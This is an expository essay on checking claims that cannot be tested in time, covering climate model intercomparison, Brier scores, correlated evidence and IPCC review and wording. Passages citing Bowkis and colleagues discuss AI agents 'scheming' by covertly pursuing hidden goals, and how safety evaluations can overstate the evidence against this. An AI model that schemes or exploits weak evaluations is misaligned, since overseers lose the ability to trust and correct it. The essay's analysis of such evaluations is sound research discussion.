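# Quality Assurance in Fields Whose Central Claims Concern Untestable Futures

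## Claims that cannot be tested in time, and what can be checked instead

Quality assurance in research is how a field finds its errors and decides how far to rely on a result. Peer review and replication are part of it, but researchers correct most errors through testing. They make a prediction, compare it with what happens, and repair or drop the theory if the two disagree. This can take decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a hypothetical medium for light waves, and the field gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, credit this kind of repeated correction for much of the progress of physics, and note that it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to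 verify.

Some fields cannot test the claims that matter most to them. An untestable claim is one whose decisive test comes too late, can happen only once, or would itself be a catastrophe. Such a claim can still be clear and either true or false, but people may have to act on it before anyone finds out which.

### Four examples

Governments planning power stations and sea walls need to know how warm the planet will get. Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses national climate policies, projects in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that warming under current policies will reach 2.7°C above the pre-industrial average by 2100, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

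Pension actuaries look equally far ahead. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) covers the main US public pension and disability programme over 75 years, which spans the remaining lifetime of nearly everyone now in it. The trustees project a deficit of 4.42% of taxable payroll for 2026–2100. Closing it would take extra income or lower costs averaging that share of payroll over the period.

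Both figures have risen recently, though no one has yet observed the outcomes they project. The climate estimate was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024, and Climate Action Tracker attributes the increase mostly to updated historical data and refined policy projections. The pension deficit was 3.82% a year earlier. The largest single cause of its increase was that the trustees lowered their long-run assumption from 1.90 children per woman to 1.75. A reviewer can dispute an assumption like that or rerun the arithmetic, but cannot yet compare the projection with the outcome.

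Claims about nuclear deterrence are even harder to test, because even the past does not settle them. The UK government states that its nuclear deterrent "has deterred the most extreme threats" to the country for over 60 years. The US National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025) attributes 80 years without nuclear use to a framework of agreements, institutions and rules, and to a taboo. The two explanations are compatible and the record fits either, but they support different policies.

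AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Its central claim is that a future, more capable system will behave safely when it has the chance to do serious harm. This claim belongs with the other three because nobody can safely test it by giving an untrusted system that chance. Bowkis and colleagues work with a specific version of the claim, that the next AI agent is not "scheming", by which they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

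### Why the decisive test is missing

The most obvious obstacle is that a reading taken in 2100 comes too late to help someone deciding in 2026. Waiting may not settle whether the long-range projections were sound anyway, since both are conditional. The 2.7°C figure assumes that current policies continue, and the group behind it wants governments to change them. The trustees likewise urge lawmakers to deal with the shortfall soon. If policymakers act on either warning, the projection's condition no longer holds, and the outcome will reveal little about the original projection. Researchers can partly get around this by rerunning an old model with the emissions or birth rates that actually occurred.

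Other claims concern events that happen only once or have never happened. Without repeated trials there is no frequency to count, and a long period without the event is weaker evidence about the risk than one might expect. Suppose the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year. The probability of eighty years without one would be about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 92%. The peaceful record therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of only two, although the higher risk is ten times as large. We also cannot determine from this calculation what caused the peace, because there is no history without nuclear weapons to compare with this one.

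Some tests are possible but too dangerous to run. A state could test whether its deterrent prevents attacks by giving it up and seeing whether anyone attacks. A company could test whether an AI system is trustworthy by putting it in a position to do great damage. Bowkis and colleagues contrast alignment research with capabilities research, where developers train a model, measure it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. In alignment, a mistaken assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone catches the error.

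Finally, a claim may concern conditions that no one has observed. Warming had reached about 1.3°C in 2024, so no one has measured the climate of a world at 2.7°C. Alignment researchers face a similar problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weak enough for people to judge the result, and that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because their intentions frequently appear in their written reasoning. A method that works under those conditions may not work on a system whose reasoning reveals less.

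### Substitute checks

Fields in this position measure a proxy, meaning something measurable now that stands in for the outcome that they cannot measure. They also organise their judgements so that errors have a better chance of coming to light. The main methods are these:

- Testing parts. Engineers who cannot try out a whole system can still test its components and the physics behind them, though parts that work separately may fail together.
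- Hindcasts. Modellers run a model on the past and compare its output with what happened. The weakness is that they usually knew the answer when they built the model.
- Model intercomparison. Separate teams run the same experiments on their own models and publish the results in a common form, which exposes conclusions that depend on one team's choices.
- Common scales for likelihood and confidence. If "likely" has an agreed numerical meaning, two readers of the same sentence will not come away with different probabilities.
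- Adversarial review, by people whose task is to find what is wrong with a conclusion. In the related practice of adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together to find out what divides them.
- Keeping score on shorter forecasts. The Social Security trustees expect the programme's reserves to run out in 2034, and most people reading that projection today will be able to check it.

All of these checks require judgment. Even for hindcasts, which look like the most objective item on the list, someone has to choose which part of the past counts. *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say*, an article in bne IntelliNews, describes an ETH Zurich study that changed how climate models are graded against observations. The models that scored best under the new method project substantially more warming than the current consensus, and the study's lead researcher,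 Gergana Gyuleva, expects 25% more warming for the same emissions.

When a claim about an AI system cannot be tested in time, researchers can check proxies instead. These include evaluations of honesty, experiments on models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, and "whitebox" probes that read a model's internal activity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the hard step is judging how much such results reveal about a different and more capable system. They class this as a task that has no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers may also improve the score without improving the property it is meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

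### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that a stated outcome occurs or is true. Confidence is a judgement of the quality and consistency of the evidence behind a statement. People often use the words interchangeably, which does little harm in ordinary cases.

Two estimates can give the same likelihood but deserve different levels of confidence. Suppose an engineer has records of 2,000 road bridges of a standard design, 100 of which needed major repairs within ten years, and puts the chance for the next bridge at 5%. A colleague gives the same 5% for a bridge made of a new material, based on one computer model. Confidence is high for the standard bridge and low for the new one. If 20 more bridges of each kind are then built and three of each need major repairs within ten years, the estimate for the standard design rises only to 5.1%. The estimate for the new material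 doubles to 10%, assuming the computer model deserved about as much weight as 20 observed bridges.

Further research could easily change a low-confidence estimate, so it may be worth paying for that research, or leaving a wider margin of safety, before building anything. If a report gives only the 5%, readers cannot tell how much confidence to place in it.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. A single forecast cannot show calibration, because if an event given an 80% chance does not happen, the forecaster may have been wrong or just unlucky.

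The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common way to score forecasts. The stated probability *p* is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², and the forecaster's overall score is the mean across forecasts. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

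If a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, each event that occurs adds a squared error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each that does not adds 0.8² = 0.64. If eight of the ten occur, the mean squared error is 0.16. If only five occur, it is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

When all the forecasts are the same, as here, the mean score equals (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of events that occurred. The first term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is zero if eight events occur and 0.09 if five do. The second is the penalty for being unable to tell which events will occur. A forecaster who knew which eight would happen, and gave 100% to those and 0% to the other two, would score zero. Calibration alone therefore shows only limited skill, since a forecaster can achieve it by knowing just the average rate at which things happen.

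The score has three limits when used for untestable claims. First, a short track record cannot separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. If ten events are independent and each really has an 80% chance, six or fewer will occur about 12% of the time. Second, the score hardly reacts to errors about rare events. Someone who gives 1% to events that happen 3% of the time understates the risk threefold, but this worsens their average score by only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004. If the event is a catastrophe, that is the most important error to detect. Third, a good record on questions that resolve within a year is only indirect evidence of skill on questions that resolve in 75 years.

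### Correlated evidence

When no single test is decisive, assessors combine many weaker pieces of evidence. The combined evidence is less convincing if the pieces are correlated, meaning that they share assumptions, data or methods and so could all be wrong for the same reason.

Climate Action Tracker calculates that dropping the US targets, after the country's exit from the Paris climate agreement, adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to its estimate of warming by the end of the century. UNEP's 2026 report contains a matching figure, but this isn't independent confirmation because UNEP used the Tracker's data.

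For the simplest situation there is a formula. Suppose *n* estimates are equally good, each with error variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of the *n* estimates then has error variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has error variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent items that the *n* correlated items are worth:

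*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten items of evidence with a correlation of *r* = 0.5 between them are worth about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and the total can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2. When the correlation is substantial, more evidence of the same kind adds little, and one item with a different weakness may add more than another hundred of the same kind.

Bowkis and colleagues apply the idea to alignment. They imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that the next AI agent is not scheming, but that all rest on the same unproven framework for understanding how agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before the papers appear, and the framework has a 90% chance of being right. A scheming agent passes each paper's test half the time if the framework is right, and passes every test if it is wrong. An agent that is not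 scheming always passes. A scheming agent's chance of passing any one test is then 55%, and a reviewer who treats ten passes as independent will conclude that the chance of scheming is about 0.06%. The correct figure is about 2.5%, some 40 times higher. Further papers within the same framework could never bring it below 2.4%, because they do not test the framework.

In practice, the reviewer doesn't know the value of *r*. Some links between papers are easy to spot, such as the use of the same technique. Others are harder to spot, such as biases that reviewers share or, where AI agents do the research, the agents' shared training. Bowkis and colleagues add that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, and a formula based on pairs will miss this. Picking out a few key papers simplifies the calculation, but the result then depends heavily on who chose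 them. Bowkis and colleagues see more promise in methods from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One proposal from that work is to build a Bayesian belief network, a diagram with probabilities attached that records which pieces of evidence depend on which.

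## Comparing climate models through common experiments

Model intercomparison is one of the main ways climate scientists check the models they use to project warming. A climate model divides the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice into cells and calculates, step by step, how heat, air and water move between them. Modelling centres have to approximate clouds and other processes smaller than a cell, and they do so in different ways. If two centres project different amounts of warming, those approximations may be the cause, or the centres may have assumed different emissions. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), part of the World Climate Research Programme, rules out the second explanation by having every centre run the same experiments with the same inputs.

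CMIP has guided this work for four decades, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, relies heavily on its results. In a guest post for Carbon Brief, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expect more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data to the current phase, CMIP7.

### The experiments

*An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current design. To take part, a centre must complete a set of baseline experiments called the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for "climate"). Most of these experiments run each model under simple, standard conditions instead of imitating real events, so that researchers can compare the models' behaviour.

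| Experiment | What modellers do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial control | Hold greenhouse gases, pollution and land use at 1850 levels | Drift, meaning warming or cooling without any outside cause, and the size of natural fluctuations |
| Abrupt quadrupling | Multiply CO2 by four at once and let the model run | How much the model eventually warms |
| Gradual increase | Raise CO2 by 1% a year, which doubles it in about 70 years | How quickly the model warms while CO2 is still rising |
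| Atmosphere only | Supply observed sea temperatures and sea ice | Whether an error arises in the atmosphere or the ocean |
| Fixed sea temperatures | Hold the sea surface at pre-industrial values and change the gases and particles in the air | How strongly those changes upset the planet's energy balance in that model |
| Historical run | Supply the greenhouse gases, pollution, volcanic eruptions and solar changes of 1850–2021 | Whether the model reproduces the observed climate |

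The quadrupling experiment gives a model's climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. The deep ocean takes many centuries to warm, so modellers estimate the end point instead of waiting for it. Let *N* be the energy the planet absorbs minus the energy it loses to space, *F* the initial imbalance from the added CO2, and *T* the warming so far. Then, approximately:

*N* = *F* − λ*T*

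Here λ is the extra energy lost to space for each degree of warming. Warming stops when *N* reaches zero, which happens at *T* = *F*/λ. Modellers plot *N* against *T* for each year of the run, extend the line to *N* = 0, and halve the answer because a quadrupling is two doublings. If a doubling adds 3.7 watts per square metre, a model with λ = 1.2 has a sensitivity of 3.1°C, and one with λ = 0.7 has 5.3°C. Different treatments of clouds can produce a gap of that size. The line tends to bend during the run, and Dunne and colleagues now recommend 300 simulated years instead of 150 for a better estimate.

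The historical run is a hindcast. It became part of the mandatory set in CMIP7 and now ends in 2021 instead of 2014, as in CMIP6. Models that simulate the carbon cycle can also do this run from CO2 emissions, calculating how much of the CO2 stays in the air. This exposes errors that remain hidden when every model is given the correct concentration. Dunne and colleagues report that CMIP6 models run in this way produced CO2 concentrations for 2014 that ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high, when the actual concentration was just under 400.

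Centres can then run projections to 2100 and beyond, using common scenarios for future emissions. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) encourage at least five runs of each scenario from slightly different starting conditions. The spread among runs of one model shows how much the results vary by chance. Any larger spread between models comes from modelling choices.

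### Open data, and how far CMIP7 has got

Centres publish their output in a common file format. The archive is spread across computers around the world, but anyone can search it as if it were in one place, according to CMIP's guidance. Researchers can therefore examine a centre's model without a supercomputer or the centre's help. Before publishing, centres must document their model, and their files must pass automated checks, according to CMIP's updates to modelling groups (2026).

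Those updates also show how openness helps with input errors. In early 2026 someone in the research community noticed that the ozone data for the historical run did not join up with the data for the control run. The suppliers issued a new version with about 10% more ozone, and CMIP's leaders advised the affected centres to repeat their historical runs if they could. In April the suppliers of the emissions data corrected two scenario files in which emissions from burning vegetation were all zero. Mistakes like these reach every model that uses the files, so comparing the models might not have revealed them.

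CMIP7 is at an early stage. According to input4MIPs' *2026-02-12 update* (2026), about 14 centres said in November 2025 that they intended to deliver control, historical and two scenario runs by 1 July 2026. The archive only became ready for data in June. In September, Hausfather wrote in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) that modelling groups were just starting the full simulations. By 16 November, centres had submitted or were about to submit enough results for a seminar, EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026). Most of what researchers know about how models compare therefore still comes from CMIP6 and earlier phases.

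### Shared code and shared targets

Many climate models are related, so similar answers from 30 of them are not 30 independent confirmations. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most CMIP5 models were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with other models.

*Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, 2023) traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and sorted them into 12 main families. Members of a family often behave alike. The family descended from the US Community Climate Model had 3 versions in CMIP3, 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6 (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022, *Supplement for 'Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks'*).

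This is correlated evidence, so adding another relative of a model already in the set provides little new information and can distort the average. Suppose that seven of ten models belong to one family and each have a sensitivity of 4.5°C, while three unrelated models each have a sensitivity of 3°C. The plain average is 4.05°C, but giving each family equal weight lowers it to about 3.4°C. Kuma found that this kind of weighting partly reconciles the differences in sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6, which suggests that some of the apparent increase came from changes in which families were represented. Equal weighting is crude, though, because centres may borrow code that performs well, and this method gives widely tested code no more weight than code used by a single centre.

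Before running the experiments, modellers "tune" a model by adjusting uncertain values, such as those that control clouds, until it matches chosen observations. Models with no code in common can therefore still be tuned to the same observations. Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk part six tuning and seasonal contrasts* (2017) quotes a survey in which 35% of modellers rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive when developing a model, while 30% would not consider it at all. A good match to that warming is a real test of the second group's models, whereas for the first group's it partly reflects the tuning.

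A model can also match the past for the wrong reasons. Pollution particles, called aerosols, reflect sunlight and offset some greenhouse warming, but no one knows exactly how much. A 2007 paper by Jeffrey Kiehl, cited in the same blog post, showed that models with higher sensitivity also had stronger aerosol cooling. In an invented example, two models both have greenhouse heating of 3 watts per square metre so far. The first has aerosol cooling of 1 watt and warms by 0.5°C per watt of net heating. The second has aerosol cooling of 1.5 watts and warms by 0.67°C per watt. Both show 1°C of warming to date, which matches the record. If greenhouse heating later doubles and the aerosols disappear, the first model warms by 3°C and the second by 4°C.

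Some groups adjust sensitivity more directly. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, discusses a model from Hamburg that its developers tuned to avoid a sensitivity of 7°C. According to the post, this was probably justified because there is plenty of evidence against such a high value. RealClimate (2016) also calls for more clarity about what each group does. Without it, an outsider cannot tell which of a model's matches with the past count as tests.

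### The "hot models" of CMIP6

With CMIP6, climate modelers had to decide what to do when apparently good models gave doubtful answers. In 2020, Mark Zelinka and colleagues found that the climate sensitivity of 27 CMIP6 models ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, with ten models above 4.5°C. No model in the previous phase had exceeded 4.7°C. Sensitivity rose mainly because warming in the new models removed or thinned more of the low cloud outside the tropics, so the planet reflected less sunlight and warmed further.

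This could have been a discovery, because the new models had more detailed cloud physics and some reproduced the present climate better than their predecessors did. To test it, researchers needed evidence that modellers had not already used for tuning, and much of that evidence came from the distant past.

Jiang Zhu and colleagues tested CESM2, a US model with a sensitivity above 5°C, on two ancient climates. For the early Eocene, a hot period about 50 million years ago, it produced tropical land temperatures above 55°C, too hot for plants to photosynthesise, yet fossils show that rainforest grew there. For the last ice age, it simulated a world more than 11°C colder than in pre-industrial times, whereas geological evidence suggests about 6°C. The group later traced part of the problem to a limit the code placed on the number of ice crystals in clouds. Removing the limit helped bring the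 simulated ice age closer to the evidence, and the model's sensitivity fell.

As another check, Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues compared the models with observed temperatures since about 1980 and found that many of the hot models had warmed too fast. This period is more useful for the comparison than the whole twentieth century because global aerosol pollution changed relatively little, so strong aerosol cooling could not mask a model's high sensitivity as easily.

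The IPCC's sixth assessment report, published in 2021, treated some models as more credible than others. It estimated sensitivity from physical understanding, observed warming and past climates rather than directly from the models. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. To project global temperature, it combined the model results with observed warming and this sensitivity estimate, which no earlier IPCC report had done. The hot models remained useful for other questions, such as how rainfall changes once the world is 2°C warmer, because the answer depends much less on how quickly a model reaches that level of warming.

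The IPCC made this choice after seeing the results, so it can be accused of discarding unwelcome answers. The best reply is the evidence from ancient climates, which existed before the models did and supported the same conclusion as recent warming. But the ETH Zurich study found that a different grading method can favour models that warm more.

### Scoring old projections

Projections from the 1970s and 1980s are now old enough to check against data that the modellers could not have seen, which a hindcast does not allow. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with five temperature records. Each comparison ran from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came first. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence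 interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

Ten of the 17 passed. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

But a projection can fail because the model is wrong or because its authors guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also calculated how much each model warmed for a given amount of heating:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in human-caused heating)

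The heating is measured in watts per square metre, and doubling CO2 produces 3.7 of them, so the result is the warming at the time CO2 has doubled. The same calculation for the real world uses estimates of the heating that actually occurred. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

James Hansen's 1988 projections illustrate the correction. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%, but it had also assumed that heating would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model responded about 21% too strongly to each unit of heating, which is within the margin of error.

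The increase from 10 to 14 makes the correction look more effective than it was. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Nobody knows the real heating exactly, so the corrected comparison has wider margins of error for many models, which makes it easier to pass.

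Some early models also did worse after the correction, because two of their errors had cancelled out. They left out the time the ocean takes to absorb heat, which made their projected warming too fast, and every greenhouse gas except CO2, which made it too slow. The most accurate of the early projections, by John Sawyer in 1972, was "somewhat fortuitous", according to RealClimate (2019).

The results are good evidence that climate scientists understood the basic response of global temperature to greenhouse gases decades ago. The 1970s models are especially impressive, since many people then thought the world had been cooling. For later projections, a forecast of "no change" is easy to beat, because extending the recent trend would have beaten it too. The 17 projections are also not independent, since five come from two papers by Hansen's group.

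The evidence is weaker for 2100. The longest comparison covers 40 years, and all of them test only the global average temperature. The method assumes that warming stays proportional to heating, which held well enough over the period but may not hold if ice sheets, forests or ocean currents change abruptly. The models that passed are also far simpler than today's, so their success supports the physics they share with current models more than it supports any current model.

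The comparison also stops in 2017. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) reports that human-caused warming was 0.27°C per decade over 2016–2025, equal to the highest rate on record, and attributes this to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker aerosol cooling.

### Trends that the models miss

A model can match average global warming but get its geographic pattern wrong. Over recent decades the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly while the eastern part has cooled slightly, but models on average show the opposite pattern. Dunne and colleagues report that observed sea-surface trends in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at or beyond the edge of the range of CMIP6 simulations.

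Cooling in the eastern Pacific also matters for global projections, because cool water there favours low cloud, which reflects sunlight. If the cooling is a natural fluctuation, it has slowed global warming only temporarily. If it is a lasting response to greenhouse gases, the models simulate that response incorrectly. Dunne and colleagues describe a concern that models may capture neither the response nor the size of natural fluctuations in these regions. Averaging more models does not remove the error if most of them err in the same direction.

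Finer grids that resolve ocean eddies and better treatment of Antarctic meltwater may reduce the mismatch. But more detail does not always improve a model. The only CMIP6 model that explicitly represented soil microbes was among the worst at reproducing the amount of soil carbon.

Researchers are starting to test whether CMIP7 does better. EERIE's November seminar covered sea-surface trends in some of the first simulations. CLIVAR, an international research programme on climate and the oceans, will bring researchers together in Boulder, Taipei and Tokyo on 6–8 January 2027 to compare the available CMIP7 runs with historical trends. The deadline for research to be considered in the IPCC's seventh report is 15 March, about nine weeks later.

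### Scenarios as inputs that nobody can validate

Unlike the physics in a climate model, emissions scenarios depend on population, technology and policy, and researchers cannot test them until the years in question arrive. Past scenarios have a poor record. In the study by Hausfather and colleagues, 8 of the 17 old projections assumed heating significantly stronger or weaker than what followed, and most overestimated future CO2.

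CMIP therefore uses scenarios to explore a range of futures, not to forecast. CMIP7 has seven scenarios. The High scenario assumes that governments roll back current climate policies, the Medium scenario extends the policies of 2025, and the Very Low scenario cuts emissions as fast as its designers consider feasible. Van Vuuren and colleagues require each scenario to be plausible, which they call "a subjective judgment". They assign no probabilities because the available methods depend on choices that many researchers in the field do not share. The scenarios also leave out the effects of climate change on the economy and society, which matters most in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

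The largest change from CMIP6 is at the top of the scenario range. Van Vuuren and colleagues now judge the old highest path, SSP5-8.5, to be implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Hausfather puts total CO2 emissions for 2024–2100 at about 3,820 billion tonnes in the new High scenario, about half the roughly 7,600 billion in SSP5-8.5. He ran both scenarios through the same simple climate model, so the drop in projected 2100 warming from 4.7°C to 3.3°C comes entirely from the change in assumed emissions and other human influences.

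Hausfather compares SSP5-8.5 with the path that current policies imply, and attributes only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap to real reductions in emissions. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was always a worst case, though many readers had taken it for a likely outcome.

The lower path does not rule out high temperatures. Hausfather's range for the High scenario is 2.6 to 4.4°C. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, warming could still exceed 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate or the carbon cycle amplifies warming more strongly. Under the same scenario, temperatures keep rising after 2100 and reach the level previously projected for 2100 around 2150.

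## How the IPCC reviews evidence and words its confidence

The IPCC relied on scientists' judgement of several kinds of evidence to estimate climate sensitivity, and preferred that estimate to the raw results of the hot models. Nobody can check the estimate directly. Its quality depends on who reviews the judgement and how clearly the report conveys its authors' confidence. The IPCC does no research of its own, but hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published studies for it, and it has detailed rules for reviewing their drafts and wording their conclusions.

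### From first draft to approved summary

Working Group I covers the physical science, including climate sensitivity. Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers cutting emissions. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the scientists who lead each group select 10 to 20 per chapter. There are usually five or six nominations for each place, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for newcomers.

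IPCC authors write a rough "zero-order draft" and review it internally. They send the first-order draft to outside experts, who can volunteer as reviewers. The second-order draft goes to both experts and governments, along with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials read. Governments then comment once more on the final draft of the summary.

Authors must reply to every comment from the first-order draft onwards, either accepting it or explaining why they reject it. Two or three review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered the comments, and advise on contentious points. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes all the outside comments and replies, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected.

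The process takes three to four years. Working Group I's 2021 physical science report had its first author meeting in June 2018. It received 78,007 comments: about 23,000 on the first-order draft, 51,000 on the second and 3,000 from governments on the final version. That is almost 400 comments for each of the 198 people who drafted the chapters, so a serious objection can easily get lost among requests for small edits. The three working groups together received nearly 200,000 comments in that cycle.

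In the last step, government delegates approve the summary line by line and try to reach consensus. They accept the full report of 2,000 to 3,000 pages as a whole. Authors attend the session and can refuse wording that their chapters do not support, but they cannot force governments to keep a sentence. In 2014 governments removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income from a Working Group III summary, but the full report kept the material.

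### The Himalayan glacier error

The Working Group II report of 2007 went through this kind of review and still stated that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035. Many of them are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that fast.

The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article based on one glaciologist's remarks. The same passage predicted that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. Those areas match the figures in a 1996 study of all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the year as 2350. The passage began by putting the area of the Himalayan glaciers at about 30,000 square kilometres, so a careful reader could have noticed the problem without finding either source.

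The published comments show that reviewers raised doubts. Japan's government asked how certain the statement was, and the hydrologist Hayley Fowler pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the Karakoram were growing. The authors told Japan that they had made appropriate revisions, and told Fowler that they had been unable to get the papers. The review editors did not stop the claim from being published, but it did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, which receives much closer attention.

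The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, after glaciologists and journalists had traced its origins. The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. That August, the council recommended stronger oversight by review editors, more attention to the most important comments, and stricter handling of sources that had not been peer-reviewed. It also criticised Working Group II for attaching "high confidence" to vague statements that had little evidence. The IPCC revised its procedures in 2010–11 and has not made a major revision since.

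Publishing the comments let outsiders see that the authors had received relevant objections and failed to act on them, though it did not prevent the error. No later mistake has attracted similar attention, but it is harder to judge whether the reforms have worked because nobody knows how many less noticeable mistakes remain in the chapters.

### The 2010 guidance note

The IPCC also changed its language for expressing certainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out a scheme that the sixth report still used.

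Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use the two ratings to assign a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. No formula determines this level, and two teams can reasonably assign different levels to the same pair of ratings.

In the 2007 report, "high confidence" had meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right, which made it look like another likelihood scale. Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped those numbers and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability. Likelihood has its own terms:

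| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know.

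They also may not state a likelihood whenever they like. What they can state depends on how much they know:

| What authors know about a quantity | What they should state |
|---|---|
| Too little to give even its direction | Evidence and agreement only |
| Its direction, or its rough order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
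| The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | A likelihood, with high or very high confidence |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, with high or very high confidence |

Authors can leave out the confidence level when it is high or very high, so a reader who sees "likely" on its own can assume that the evidence is good.

In every case the chapter should contain a "traceable account" of how its authors reached their judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest, but don't require, that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

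### Climate sensitivity in the sixth report

The lines of evidence behind the sensitivity estimate have different weaknesses. Uncertainty about aerosols, for instance, affects estimates from recent warming much more than estimates from the last ice age. The evidence was strong enough to give the range a probability, so the IPCC could use the likelihood scale.

The Summary for Policymakers gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C with high confidence, where "likely" means at least a 66% chance that the true value lies within the range. It also gives a very likely range (at least a 90% chance) of 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end. The previous report's likely range was twice as wide, at 1.5 to 4.5°C.

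The two ends of the range have different confidence levels because no single line of evidence could rule out a climate sensitivity above 5°C. The upper limit comes from combining the lines of evidence, so it depends more than the lower limit does on whether their errors are independent.

This is more informative than a range alone. A planner who divides the 10% outside the very likely range equally would get a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C. Medium confidence is a reason to treat that figure with caution, but the planner still can't tell from it whether to use 5%, 10% or something else.

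### How people read the terms

In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed IPCC sentences containing these words to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. People's answers were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. This error can matter for decisions, because someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70% is allowing a 30% chance that the outcome won't happen, three times the IPCC's maximum. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought answers closer to the official meaning. The sixth report's summary instead defines the terms in a footnote.

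IPCC authors have trouble with the terms too. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked experts working on the sixth cycle for the lower and upper probability that each phrase conveyed. They counted an answer as correct if the whole range fell within the official one.

| Phrase | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
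| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
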